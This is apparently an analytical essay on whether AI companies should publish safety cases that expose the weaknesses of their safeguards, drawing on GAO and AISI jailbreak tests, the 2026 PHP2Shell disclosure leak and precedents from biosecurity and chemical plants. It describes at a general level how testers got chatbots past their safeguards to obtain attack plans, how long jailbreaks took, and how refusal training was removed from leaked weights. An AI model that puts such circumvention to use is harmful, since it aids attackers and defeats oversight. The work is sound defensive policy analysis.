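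The race leaves out several things that could change the result. Readers have to report the flaws they find, and the company has to repair them. There may also be more than one flaw. If there are three independent flaws and attackers need only one, their chance of finding at least one first is 85% without publication, 78% with publication and ten readers, and 92% with publication and one reader. The race also assumes constant odds of finding a flaw, which suits a random search better than a methodical one, where each failure rules something out. The biggest problem is that all the numbers are invented, and tests of real safeguards supply only a few of the numbers a company would need.

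### What tests of AI safeguards have found

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* on November 18. Two of the chatbots gave the testers usable information for a bombing and the other two for an attack on the electrical grid. Each produced its plan in less than 12 hours. All four refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts at some point, but the testers got around these safeguards with techniques that GAO calls common.

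The success rate was therefore four out of four, but this is a small sample, with one test per chatbot. If such attempts succeeded only half the time, four in a row would succeed once in 16 tries. The rate for individual requests was much lower. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), one company looked at more than 300 of the testers' prompts and said that a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to safer suggestions. The testers still got what they wanted from that chatbot, so an average across prompts reveals little about what a persistent user can obtain.

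The developers didn't know about the tests, so the testers presumably had no inside help. GAO does not say in its summary whether the testers had read the companies' safety documents. Since common techniques were enough, reading those documents could hardly have helped much. In Swire's terms, the relevant knowledge was already in the public domain. GAO similarly noted that the plans contained no new information, though they took hours to assemble instead of weeks or months.

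FedScoop also reported that GAO withheld its prompts, the details of the attacks and the identity of the chatbot in each test. Readers can still judge the main finding, so this is a reasonable example of publishing a result without the means to repeat it. All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the spring. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models and said it designs its safeguards assuming that attackers can defeat any single one.

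The tests are less informative about biological weapons, where safeguards can be much stronger. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that one model's safeguards took about five hours to break for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The speaker attributed improvements in safeguards to effort and investment rather than to more capable models.

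Experts at Britain's AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined over two years of tests, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). However, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that protection still varies between companies.

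AISI's testers are specialists who work with developers, and some developers have let government testers examine non-public versions of their filters. If the testers had that kind of access to both models, the fortyfold gain could not have come from secrecy. The newer safeguards would be stronger even against people who knew how they worked, which meets the standard Kerckhoffs set for ciphers. But the figure compares two models, not testers with and without access, so it doesn't show how much the access helped.

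An expert who can defeat a safeguard in five hours saves at most five hours by reading about it first. A less skilled attacker might save weeks, or succeed instead of giving up. These tests provide no figures for less skilled attackers, although the lone novice is the main threat in the invented safety case.

Bug bounties could fill part of this gap because they attract people of varying skill. Anthropic runs one for universal jailbreaks, but readers can't tell from the size of the reward how many people tried, how long they spent or how many succeeded. A company could publish those figures, along with what it told participants about its safeguards, without describing any jailbreaks. The figures could still understate how easily the safeguards can be broken, because a bounty hunter may stop when the reward no longer seems worth the effort, and a criminal could sell a good jailbreak instead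 of reporting it.

### The missing experiment

No known study isolates the effect of publishing a safety case on attackers' success. Attackers who know how an AI defense works and adapt to it generally do better than those who don't, but they may know far more than a safety case would tell them.

Evidence from software is an imperfect substitute. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that researchers' full disclosure of a flaw made attacks on it spread faster than limited disclosure did. Because the disclosures were about specific flaws, the result is more relevant to the 30 successful requests than to a general description of the filter.

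An experiment on safety cases would be fairly simple to design. A company could recruit testers of similar skill and randomly give each one nothing, the redacted public version of a safety case, or the private version. All would attack the same model under the same rules, and the company would record how long each took to succeed. The difference between the first two groups would show how much the public version helps attackers, and the difference between the last two would show how much the redactions slow them down.

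A company would need about 60 successful testers in each of the experiment's two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attackers' average from 100 days to 60, as in the invented race. AISI's experts might each take several hours to succeed, but novices could take months, and many would never succeed. The company would also have to keep the successful attacks secret, and would probably want to run the experiment on a copy of the model that could not give anyone real instructions.

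This would measure only how much the versions help attackers. To measure how much they help defenders, the company could give the same versions to statisticians, biologists and security researchers and count the real faults they reported. It could also plant a few known mistakes, such as an unsupported assumption of independence, and see how many readers noticed them.

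## Whether weaknesses can be repaired before they are exploited

A published list of weaknesses is most dangerous while the weaknesses still exist. If a company repairs them first, it can publish the list with much less risk, and outsiders can check the work. Software companies and the researchers who find flaws in their products argued for years about how long a repair should take and what should happen if it never comes, and eventually settled on a compromise. AI made that compromise harder to maintain in 2026. Some weaknesses of AI models also have no known repair.

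### How software security arrived at a deadline

In the early 1990s, researchers who found a flaw in a program often reported it privately to the program's maker or to CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University. Makers ignored many of these reports. Repairs cost money, and customers who hadn't heard of a flaw didn't complain about it.

Some researchers turned to full disclosure, which Hall and colleagues define as sharing all information about an attack with the public immediately. They posted flaws to mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Software makers could no longer ignore the flaws, but attackers read the same lists, and customers had no protection until a patch arrived.

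Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. The researcher tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. A fixed deadline discourages the maker from stalling, because the details come out whether or not the patch is ready. CERT/CC adopted a deadline of 45 days in 2000. The best-known deadline, 90 days, comes from Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014. In 2021 the team began waiting another 30 days after a timely patch before publishing the details, so that users could install it. It gives the maker only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

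### Whether publication speeds up repairs or attacks

The deadline is useful only if software makers respond to the threat of publication. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that ran a public database of flaws. They estimated that disclosure made a maker 137% more likely to release a patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Makers were slower to repair flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that makers may have communicated better with CERT/CC or valued its analysis. If so, a trusted intermediary may also speed up repairs.

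Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering research, plotted the group's raw data on how long flaws survived, and the curves seemed to contradict the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. Both results could be right. Makers patch severe flaws faster, so if researchers reported the worst flaws privately and posted the minor ones, private reporting would look faster than it was. The estimated effect of publicity therefore depends on how well a study adjusts for differences such as severity.

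Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attacks on decoy computers. When a software maker patched a secret flaw, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined, whereas patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. The jump probably happened because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program. An AI company that runs its filter on its own servers has an advantage, because attackers have no copies to compare and can only notice that a request that used to work now fails.

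Publishing a working attack before there is a patch is harder to defend. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analyzed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. They found that releasing attack code early gave criminals a head start and did not make companies fix the flaws faster, according to Help Net Security's summary, *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. This need not conflict with the 29 days reported by Arora and colleagues, who measured how fast makers wrote patches. The later study looked at corporate networks, whose owners have to install them. The 30 successful requests in the invented safety case are the equivalent of attack code, and nothing in this research suggests that publishing them before a repair would help.

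### Whether flaws run out

Repairing a flaw helps more if few others remain. Eric Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, doubted that few usually do. He could not rule out that people went on finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years, which would suggest that many remained. In that case, repairing one flaw leaves attackers with nearly as many as before, and publishing it tells them about one they might never have found. Publication is then worthwhile only if attackers were fairly likely to find the same flaw themselves.

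Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) gave a more hopeful answer in *Milk or Wine*. They traced the reported flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. About 62% of the flaws were already in the code when the period began. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent over time, which is good evidence that fewer remained. But the decline was slow, as the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

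If flaws in the invented filter had a median lifetime of 2.6 years, people would find only about 23% of them in the first year, and the company might replace the model before they found the rest. The repairs would still be useful if the next filter inherited them. But there are so many ways to reword a request that the filter may be closer to Rescorla's case than OpenBSD was.

Rescorla's argument is weaker when several people find the same flaw at about the same time, because attackers could probably have found it too. AI tools now make such overlap more likely, as the developers of the programming language PHP learned in 2026.

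### The PHP leak of October 2026

The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. More than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially vulnerable, according to *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026).

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that in 2024 a developer noticed the problem underlying one of these weaknesses while repairing something else. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking other people's extensions. The security team worked by consensus, could not agree, and started and stopped for months. The Foundation calls this delay "a structural failure". The team also had no deadline, since no outsider was waiting to publish.

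On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack it had found in an audit under an OpenAI program. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and another firm, Wiz, followed on August 24. The Foundation made the repair its top priority, and everyone involved agreed to say nothing publicly until a joint release on October 22.

The PHP2Shell flaws did not stay secret until the planned patch release. Attackers first tried to exploit them on October 17, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). On October 20 the flaws' catalog numbers began to circulate on internet forums, and the PHP project rescheduled the release for a day earlier. Calif then mistakenly posted a video of the attack. On the morning of October 21 the software distributor Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance, published it more than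 six hours early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) quotes the Foundation's complaint that attackers could now study the patch while other users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by saying that attacks had already begun. The Foundation replied that it had found no working public exploit.

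The most important detail for safety cases is Katie Moussouris's observation that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) repeats Lorenc's account that a researcher had mentioned only that a PHP flaw was coming, and that his team found the flaws the same night with an advanced AI model. In 2008, Moussouris helped organize one of the first large joint disclosures, of a flaw in the internet's naming system. Those patches were hard to interpret, and the details of the flaw stayed secret for 13 days after their release, until a security firm published them by accident.

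The damage was smaller than many people had feared. By October 26, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The confirmed successes were 35 break-ins on decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to attack. Four days later, Jones (2026) reported in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* that a group with suspected links to China had used AI and an additional flaw to take full control of 25 firewall and management servers. No WordPress site had been broken into by then.

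In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the low number of victims, because the reaction probably kept that number low. Britain alone took more than 30 government services offline while it installed the patches.

The October repair was also incomplete. In November PHP patched seven critical flaws, one of which was left over from that repair, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). An AI company that publishes a weakness as soon as it thinks it has fixed it likewise risks revealing a weakness that attackers can still exploit.

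### Shorter or longer delays

PHP's experience supports both a shorter and a longer delay. The argument for a shorter one is that secrets leak. Suppose that *k* parties know about a flaw and each has a probability *q* of leaking it on any day. If they leak independently, the chance that the secret lasts *T* days is

(1 − *q*)^(*kT*).

If each party has a 0.1% chance of leaking on any given day, four parties have a 70% chance of keeping a flaw secret for 90 days, but ten have only a 41% chance. Cutting the delay to 30 days raises the ten parties' chance to 74%. This calculation leaves out people who find the flaw on their own, which AI has made easier. Moussouris expects many more of these joint disclosures as researchers use AI to audit the same widely used code.

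But a short deadline can expire before a repair is ready. The PHP team took 71 days to produce a repair after Calif's report, with several people working full time and eventually through weekends. A 30-day deadline would have exposed millions of servers with no patch available. AI has also added to the maintainers' workload. Between July 1 and the October release, the PHP team worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

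Lorenc would keep the delay but end it when there is evidence of attacks. Project Zero's seven-day limit follows similar reasoning, although it still gives the maker some time. Deciding what counts as evidence is difficult, since Lorenc and the PHP Foundation disagreed about this within hours.

In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. Companies that build on the product can then prepare for a patch. The announcement contains no technical details, but Lorenc's team found the PHP flaws after a hint that was hardly more specific.

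The extra 30 days for installing patches may help less than they once did. Within hours of the firm Searchlight Cyber disclosing an attack on WordPress on July 17, 2026, other people published tools to carry it out, according to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026). Searchlight's researcher released the full method only after the tools were circulating.

A single deadline probably suits few flaws. Two days after the October release, someone published another PHP flaw (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The PHP Foundation left it for a routine update in November because an attack needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). A deadline for AI weaknesses could likewise depend on how often an attack works and how much harm it could do.

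### What an AI company can repair

An AI company can make some repairs much faster than PHP could. If attackers use a particular disguise to get past the invented filter, the company can add a rule against it within hours, and users don't have to install anything. In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested a more general version. They took one example of each type of jailbreak, had a model generate many similar ones, and trained a filter on the results. The best method cut the success rate of jailbreaks of those types by a factor of more than 240, and of unfamiliar variants by more than 15.

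In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT would sometimes reproduce its training data, including personal information, if a user asked it to repeat one word forever. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later. They warned that blocking such requests would stop that attack but leave the underlying weakness, which was that the model had memorized the data. Similarly, a filter rule that blocks one way of disguising a request doesn't fix the weakness the request exploits.

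Other weaknesses can be repaired only by retraining. The hypothetical filter does worse in one kind of conversation, and no simple rule will fix that without also blocking many harmless conversations. The company has to collect new examples, retrain the filter, and check that it has not become worse elsewhere. This might take weeks, during which the company could restrict that kind of conversation to trusted accounts.

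A third group of weaknesses has no known complete repair. Researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and more than a decade of work has not produced a general fix. Language models have a similar weakness, in that a request they would refuse may succeed when reworded. A company can make successful rewordings rarer and harder to find, but it can't honestly promise to eliminate them by a particular date.

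Once a model's weights are released, its developer cannot repair the copies that other people hold. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers, someone posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove the files but could not delete the copies people had already downloaded. The only safeguard left in a copy is refusal training, and *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) reports removing it from a later Meta model for less than $200. A developer that wants a released model to lack dangerous knowledge has to keep that knowledge out before release. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) describes doing this by filtering the training data. The resulting models resisted substantial efforts to teach them the missing biology, but they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in a request.

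### Reporting flaws in AI models

Software companies can repair flaws before attackers use them partly because outsiders know where to report them. Longpre and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lags far behind, and they propose three changes. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that companies could reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. Developers would run broad disclosure programs and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A shared system would send each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

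The last proposal, coordinated disclosure, matters most for safety cases, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and those companies would have time to repair their filters before anyone published it. But every additional recipient could leak the attack, as the PHP leak shows, and an AI company may work out the whole attack from even a vague warning. A coordinator could reduce this risk by testing the disguise on each developer's model and contacting only the developers whose models fail.

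AI flaws are also harder to describe than software flaws. A chat model may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth, so a useful report has to state how often the attack works and on which version of the model. Developers must also decide when a flaw counts as repaired. In the invented case, a disguise labeled F succeeded in 30 of 50 attempts. If the company changes its filter and F then fails 50 times in a row, the true success rate could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, twice the filter's average miss rate before the repair. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 consecutive failures.

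### A rule for the invented company

A company could decide what to publish by asking how long each weakness will take to repair and whether the details would still be dangerous afterward.

| Weakness | Repair | What to publish, and when |
|---|---|---|
| The argument assumes that failures are independent | Hours, by correcting the calculation | The correction, at once |
| Disguise F defeats the filter | Hours for this company, perhaps weeks for others | The grouped test results after its own repair; a description of F after other developers have repaired theirs |
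| The filter does worse in one kind of conversation | Weeks of retraining | That a weakness exists, at once; which conversation, after tests confirm the repair |
| Staff take two days to review an account | Weeks, by hiring and training | The length of the delay, after the company has shortened it |
| Some unknown rewording will always get through | None known | The limitation and what the company does about it, at once; working examples, never |
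| The bare model helps novices plan an attack | None for a copy that someone has stolen | The finding, at once; the dangerous answers, never |

The rule needs a deadline, because the 2024 delay at PHP shows how easily a repair can stall without one. But the usual penalty for missing a deadline is publication of the details, and nobody should publish a working route to biological weapons advice because a company was slow. The company would know this, so the threat would do little to speed up the repair. Publication would also do little to help ordinary users, because a chat model's customers cannot stop a stranger from misusing it, whereas the owner of a flawed web server can switch the server off.

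A different penalty would work better. If F still defeated the filter after 90 days, an outside reviewer could announce that the company had left a serious weakness in its biological safeguards open, and the company could be required to stop answering advanced biology questions from unverified accounts until it fixed the weakness. Lost sales would then put pressure on the company, as publication does in software. Ninety days is arguably far too long for a disguise that succeeds 60% of the time. Adding a filter rule takes hours, so a limit of a week seems reasonable.

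People who favor withholding would object to the entries marked "at once", because telling the public that one kind of conversation is weak invites attackers to look for the weakness, and AI tools could help them find it quickly. They could also cite PHP's incomplete repair as a reason to wait until well after a company believes it has finished. The company could answer part of this objection by not announcing the weakness until it has restricted that kind of conversation to trusted accounts, which should take days.

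People who favor publication would object more to never publishing weaknesses that have no known repair. These weaknesses most affect whether the model is safe to sell, and the company decides which weaknesses go in this group. A company that had not tried very hard to repair a weakness could call it unrepairable and withhold the evidence. Reviewers with access to the working examples could test that claim by attempting a repair, and Peng and colleagues' result suggests that one example of each disguise may be enough to start.

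## What withholding achieved in biology and at chemical plants

Some weaknesses in AI safeguards have no known repair, so a company that withholds the details may have to keep withholding them for as long as it sells the model. Biologists and the regulators of American chemical plants have faced similar choices, and five of their disputes show what happened when someone tried to keep dangerous details from the public. Three were about safeguards or accidents: the protection of the milk supply, the screening of DNA orders, and the worst accidents that chemical plants could suffer. The other two, about a virus and a toxin, are less like a safety case but show more about how experts judge a hazard.

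### A paper on poisoning milk

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modeled the casualties and economic losses that would follow if a terrorist put botulinum toxin into the American milk supply. They thought the existing protection was too weak, partly because the federal guidelines were voluntary. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, they wanted better pasteurization, mandatory guidelines and a test of all milk before delivery. The added cost would have been about a cent per half-gallon, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). Their paper, though written by outsiders, resembled the list of known weaknesses in a safety case.

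The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish the paper on May 25. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US health department, urged the Academy's president, Bruce Alberts, to keep it secret and called it a "roadmap for terrorists". He objected to its details about doses and weak points in the supply chain, according to HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*. After several weeks of talks, the journal published the paper without substantive changes, BioEd Online reported.

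Alberts argued that there was "everything to be gained" by alerting the public and state governments, who could press dairies to follow the guidelines. A department spokesman replied that the consequences could be dire and that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with them. That was a fair point, since a journal gets credit for an important paper but doesn't have to deal with an attack. But the department also had a conflict of interest, because the guidelines that Wein and Liu criticized came from the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of the department. An AI company has the same conflict when it redacts a weakness in its own filter.

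Withholding the paper in June would have achieved less than Simonson hoped. Wein had already described the scenario in a *New York Times* essay in May, according to the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, and journalists had advance copies of the paper. Critics on the Federation of American Scientists website also disagreed with the health department's view that the paper was too useful to terrorists. They thought it was too unrealistic to be of much use, calling it a mathematical model built on "a thin supposition" about what terrorists can do.

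No attack of this kind is known to have followed. But publication may not deserve credit for any improvement in safety. Wein said that dairies had changed their pasteurization since the attacks of September 2001, so the true toll might be lower than he and Liu had calculated, but those changes came before the paper.

### Bird flu research and a reversed redaction

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that often kills the people it infects but does not spread easily among them. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altered versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. *Science* and *Nature* planned to publish the papers. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended publishing the finding that H5N1 could cause a pandemic but leaving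 out the details someone would need to make the altered viruses.

The advice was not binding, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the work, agreed with it in December, and both journals waited, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. In February 2012 a panel convened by the World Health Organization supported full publication, MDedge reported. The authors revised their papers, and the board met again at the end of March. Its members questioned the authors and heard a classified security briefing. They also considered data on the virus's spread that was "highly pertinent" but not yet published, according to NIH.

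The board reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further clarification. Most members now thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the findings could help health officials recognize threatening strains in birds and other animals, and that other countries might stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding useful information.

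The six dissenters had read the same Fouchier paper and judged it "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits, because surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The dispute was therefore partly factual, and full access to the evidence did not settle it. A panel of three drawn at random from those 18 members would have had about a 25% chance of a majority against publication. An AI company that relies on a handful of reviewers should likewise expect the answer to depend partly on which reviewers it happens to choose.

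Without a secure way to give sensitive findings to people with a legitimate use for them, redaction would have kept the details from the health officials watching for dangerous strains as well as from terrorists. The board saw a "pressing need" for such a mechanism and noted that many of the obstacles were legal.

Both papers appeared by the end of June 2012. The delay lasted about six months and gave the authors time to correct a misunderstanding about how dangerous their viruses were. The episode supports the argument that waiting is easier to reverse than publishing. It also shows that an early judgment can be wrong when it rests on an unclear document. The board said that the time to deal with such risks is early in the research, not when a manuscript is ready for publication.

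### The toxin called "type H"

Scientists recognize seven types of botulinum toxin, A to G. In 2013 researchers reported an eighth, isolated from a case of infant botulism, and wrote that existing antitoxins did not neutralize it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that the researchers asked the journal to let them publish without putting the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed. If the toxin really had no treatment, withholding the sequence was an obvious precaution.

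Later studies found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that existing antitoxins could neutralize it, though much less efficiently than they neutralize the standard types, according to the 2018 review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*. It is no longer called type H. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* likewise reports that antitoxins neutralized the toxin in later work, though not in the first tests.

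The main reason for secrecy had therefore been overstated, and scientists learned this only from further tests. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* suggests that withholding the sequence may even have increased the risk. A published report of an untreatable toxin with its sequence missing could tell a terrorist where to look, the attention hazard that Bostrom described. Withholding the sequence from everyone could also slow the laboratories that could check the claim or improve the antitoxin.

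The researchers were not careless, since their first tests included the standard one and the toxin is in fact harder to neutralize than others. But they could have kept the sequence out of a public database and still shared it with other specialists. An AI company could make a similar mistake about capabilities if it announced that its bare model gives novices dangerous help but showed nobody the test. If the test was flawed, the company would have advertised a danger that may not exist, and no outsider could correct the error.

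### DNA screening and managed access

Companies that make DNA to order screen each order for dangerous sequences, much as the invented company's filter screens requests. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the biochemist David Baker, used AI to generate altered versions of the code for a known toxin. They sent the altered versions to four DNA companies, and nearly all the versions passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT. At a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told the researchers that they probably didn't want to distribute their paper.

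They worked on a repair first. Researchers from several organizations updated the screening software, and companies put it into use. The main paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* on October 2, 2025, two years after the workshop. That is about eight times the 90 days that software researchers usually allow before disclosing a flaw. The updated tools still missed some altered sequences, but they closed most of the gap before the paper drew wide attention to it.

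The public paper explains the weakness and the repair. The most sensitive data and code are available only through managed access, run by a nonprofit called the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and biosecurity experts review the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The nonprofit sorts the material by how dangerous it is, so that requests for fairly harmless material don't need the strictest check. This system is close to what the NSABB had asked for 13 years earlier.

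Managed access lets a critic of Microsoft apply to the nonprofit without Microsoft's permission, whereas in AI companies' current tiered disclosure, Anthropic and OpenAI choose or approve the outsiders who see their private reports. The invented company could let critics apply in the same way by depositing its 30 successful requests with an independent body. A statistician who doubted the assumption of independence could then ask to see them, even if the company would never have invited that person.

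Under this system, every approved reader could leak the material, and a rival state could probably find an applicant with real credentials. The gatekeeper also needs steady funding from someone who does not care which applicants it accepts. Developers replace models within months, so a long review would discourage critics who want to comment while a safety case is still current.

This dispute turned out best of the five, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. There are few DNA screening companies, so the researchers could find and warn the main ones. They also lost nothing by publishing, because they did not sell the flawed product, whereas an AI company that reports a flaw in its own safeguards has to publicize its own failure.

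### Accident scenarios at chemical plants

After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US Congress required plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to plan for accidents. Each plant must send the government a risk management plan that covers its past accidents, prevention program and emergency arrangements, and includes scenarios showing how far a toxic cloud or an explosion could reach. More than 15,000 facilities had to comply. These plans are the closest precedent for published AI safety cases, because companies write them about their own hazards for readers who include regulators, neighbors and possibly attackers.

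The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted the public to read the plans because it believed that regulation alone would not guarantee safety and that informed neighbors would push plants to reduce their risks. It designed an electronic form that it could put on the internet. The Federal Bureau of Investigation and the intelligence agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for targets. The EPA posted the plans without the scenarios, but people could still request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

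Congress closed that route with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (U.S. Congress, 1999). It also ordered one study of how much posting the scenarios online would increase the risk of terrorism, and another of how much disclosure would encourage plants to prevent accidents. The government then had a year to write rules that took both into account. Meanwhile, most plants had to hold a public meeting to discuss their plans and summarize the scenarios, and certify to the FBI that they had done so.

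The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded that terrorists might well try to cause a chemical release. It warned that the scenarios would offer "one-stop shopping" to anyone choosing among the 15,000 plants. It judged the internet the riskiest way to publish the scenarios because nobody could monitor who was reading, and said that requiring readers to identify themselves would be safer.

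EPA studied the benefits of disclosure and concluded that it would probably make accidents significantly fewer and less severe. Its main evidence was the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of pollution. Plants that the press had named as the worst polluters later cut their emissions significantly more than other plants did, including those in the same industry. Critics attributed the cuts mainly to economics and to other regulations. Also, if some plants were named because of an unusually bad year, their emissions would have fallen anyway. EPA accepted that publicity was only one of several causes of the cuts.

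Neither agency quantified its conclusion. In the final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (Department of Justice and EPA, 2000), they explained that the effects of releasing the scenarios "cannot be measured directly" because the scenarios were not yet public. The same difficulty applies to anything a government or company has always withheld.

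The Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000) divided the information among several groups of readers, and it was still in force in August 2026.

| Information | Who can see it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive details, such as the safety systems a plant took into account | Anyone, online | None |
| Whether an address might lie in a danger zone | Anyone, online, by telephone or by mail | None |
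| Full scenarios for plants anywhere in the country | Anyone who visits a federal reading room | Photo identification, ten plants a month, no copying |
| Full scenarios for plants near a person's home or work | The same visitors | Proof of where they live or work |
| Electronic copies of the scenarios | Government officials | Official use only |

There are 55 reading rooms, according to FR Tracker, and visitors may take notes. The monthly limit hardly affects a resident who is worried about two or three plants. But one person would need 125 years to read the scenarios for 15,000 plants, and a hundred people sharing the work would need 15 months and would leave their signatures. The limit therefore does little to protect any single scenario but makes it hard to collect them all, which matters because a terrorist would benefit most from comparing all the plants. For the same reason, officials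 may not publish a national ranking.

The two agencies treated the plants' safety systems as less sensitive than the consequences of an accident, whereas AI companies usually publish what a model can do and withhold the details of its safeguards. This difference makes sense because the attackers face different problems. With 15,000 plants to choose from, a terrorist's difficulty is finding the one where an attack would hurt the most people. The most capable AI models are few and well known, so a criminal's difficulty is getting past the safeguards. The online database also lists only the kinds of safety system, not how to defeat them, so it is a precedent for publishing a filter's general design but not its failures.

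Opponents of the rule thought the information would leak. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Proposed EPA Rule Would Assist Terrorists* (2000) predicted that activists would put dangerous information online anyway. The law has gaps. Its penalties are fines, not prison, and they apply to officials and approved researchers but not to ordinary visitors. Plant owners may publish their own scenarios, and states may release data they collect under their own laws. Congress accepted these limits and settled for making a complete collection of the information hard to assemble.

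### Four changes of policy in nine years

The restrictions on the scenarios have stayed much the same since 2000, but EPA has repeatedly changed its position on whether plants must give the public other safety information, such as their accident history and emergency arrangements. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) recounts the changes. In 2017 the agency required plants to answer information requests from any member of the public within 45 days. In 2019 it dropped the requirement, saying it had given too little weight to terrorism. In 2024 it restored the requirement, but only for requests from people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant, a distance that covers 90% of the worst toxic scenarios. In February 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement again.

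The evidence changed much less than the policy did. To justify the 2019 decision, EPA cited the Justice Department's assessment from 2000. In 2024 it cited two studies which found that available information had not contributed to deliberate attacks, and that the regulated industries had suffered none since the 1970s. That record is weak evidence about the effect of publishing the scenarios, because it covers hardly any time when a terrorist could easily have read them. The plans only began in 1999, and the government restricted the scenarios almost immediately. Supporters of secrecy could also cite the lack of attacks as proof that secrecy works.

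Under the 2026 proposal, EPA would itself publish much of the information in an online database, but it would remove the map and let people search only by county or plant name. It estimates that plants would save about $12.7 million a year because they would no longer have to answer requests. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative (EDGI 2026), a research group, argued that EPA had not adequately justified the limits and that these would put emergency workers and neighbors at unnecessary risk. It added that EPA had made it harder for the public to comment by already removing some information. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) reported that a final rule was expected later in the year, but the rule was still a proposal on November 12.

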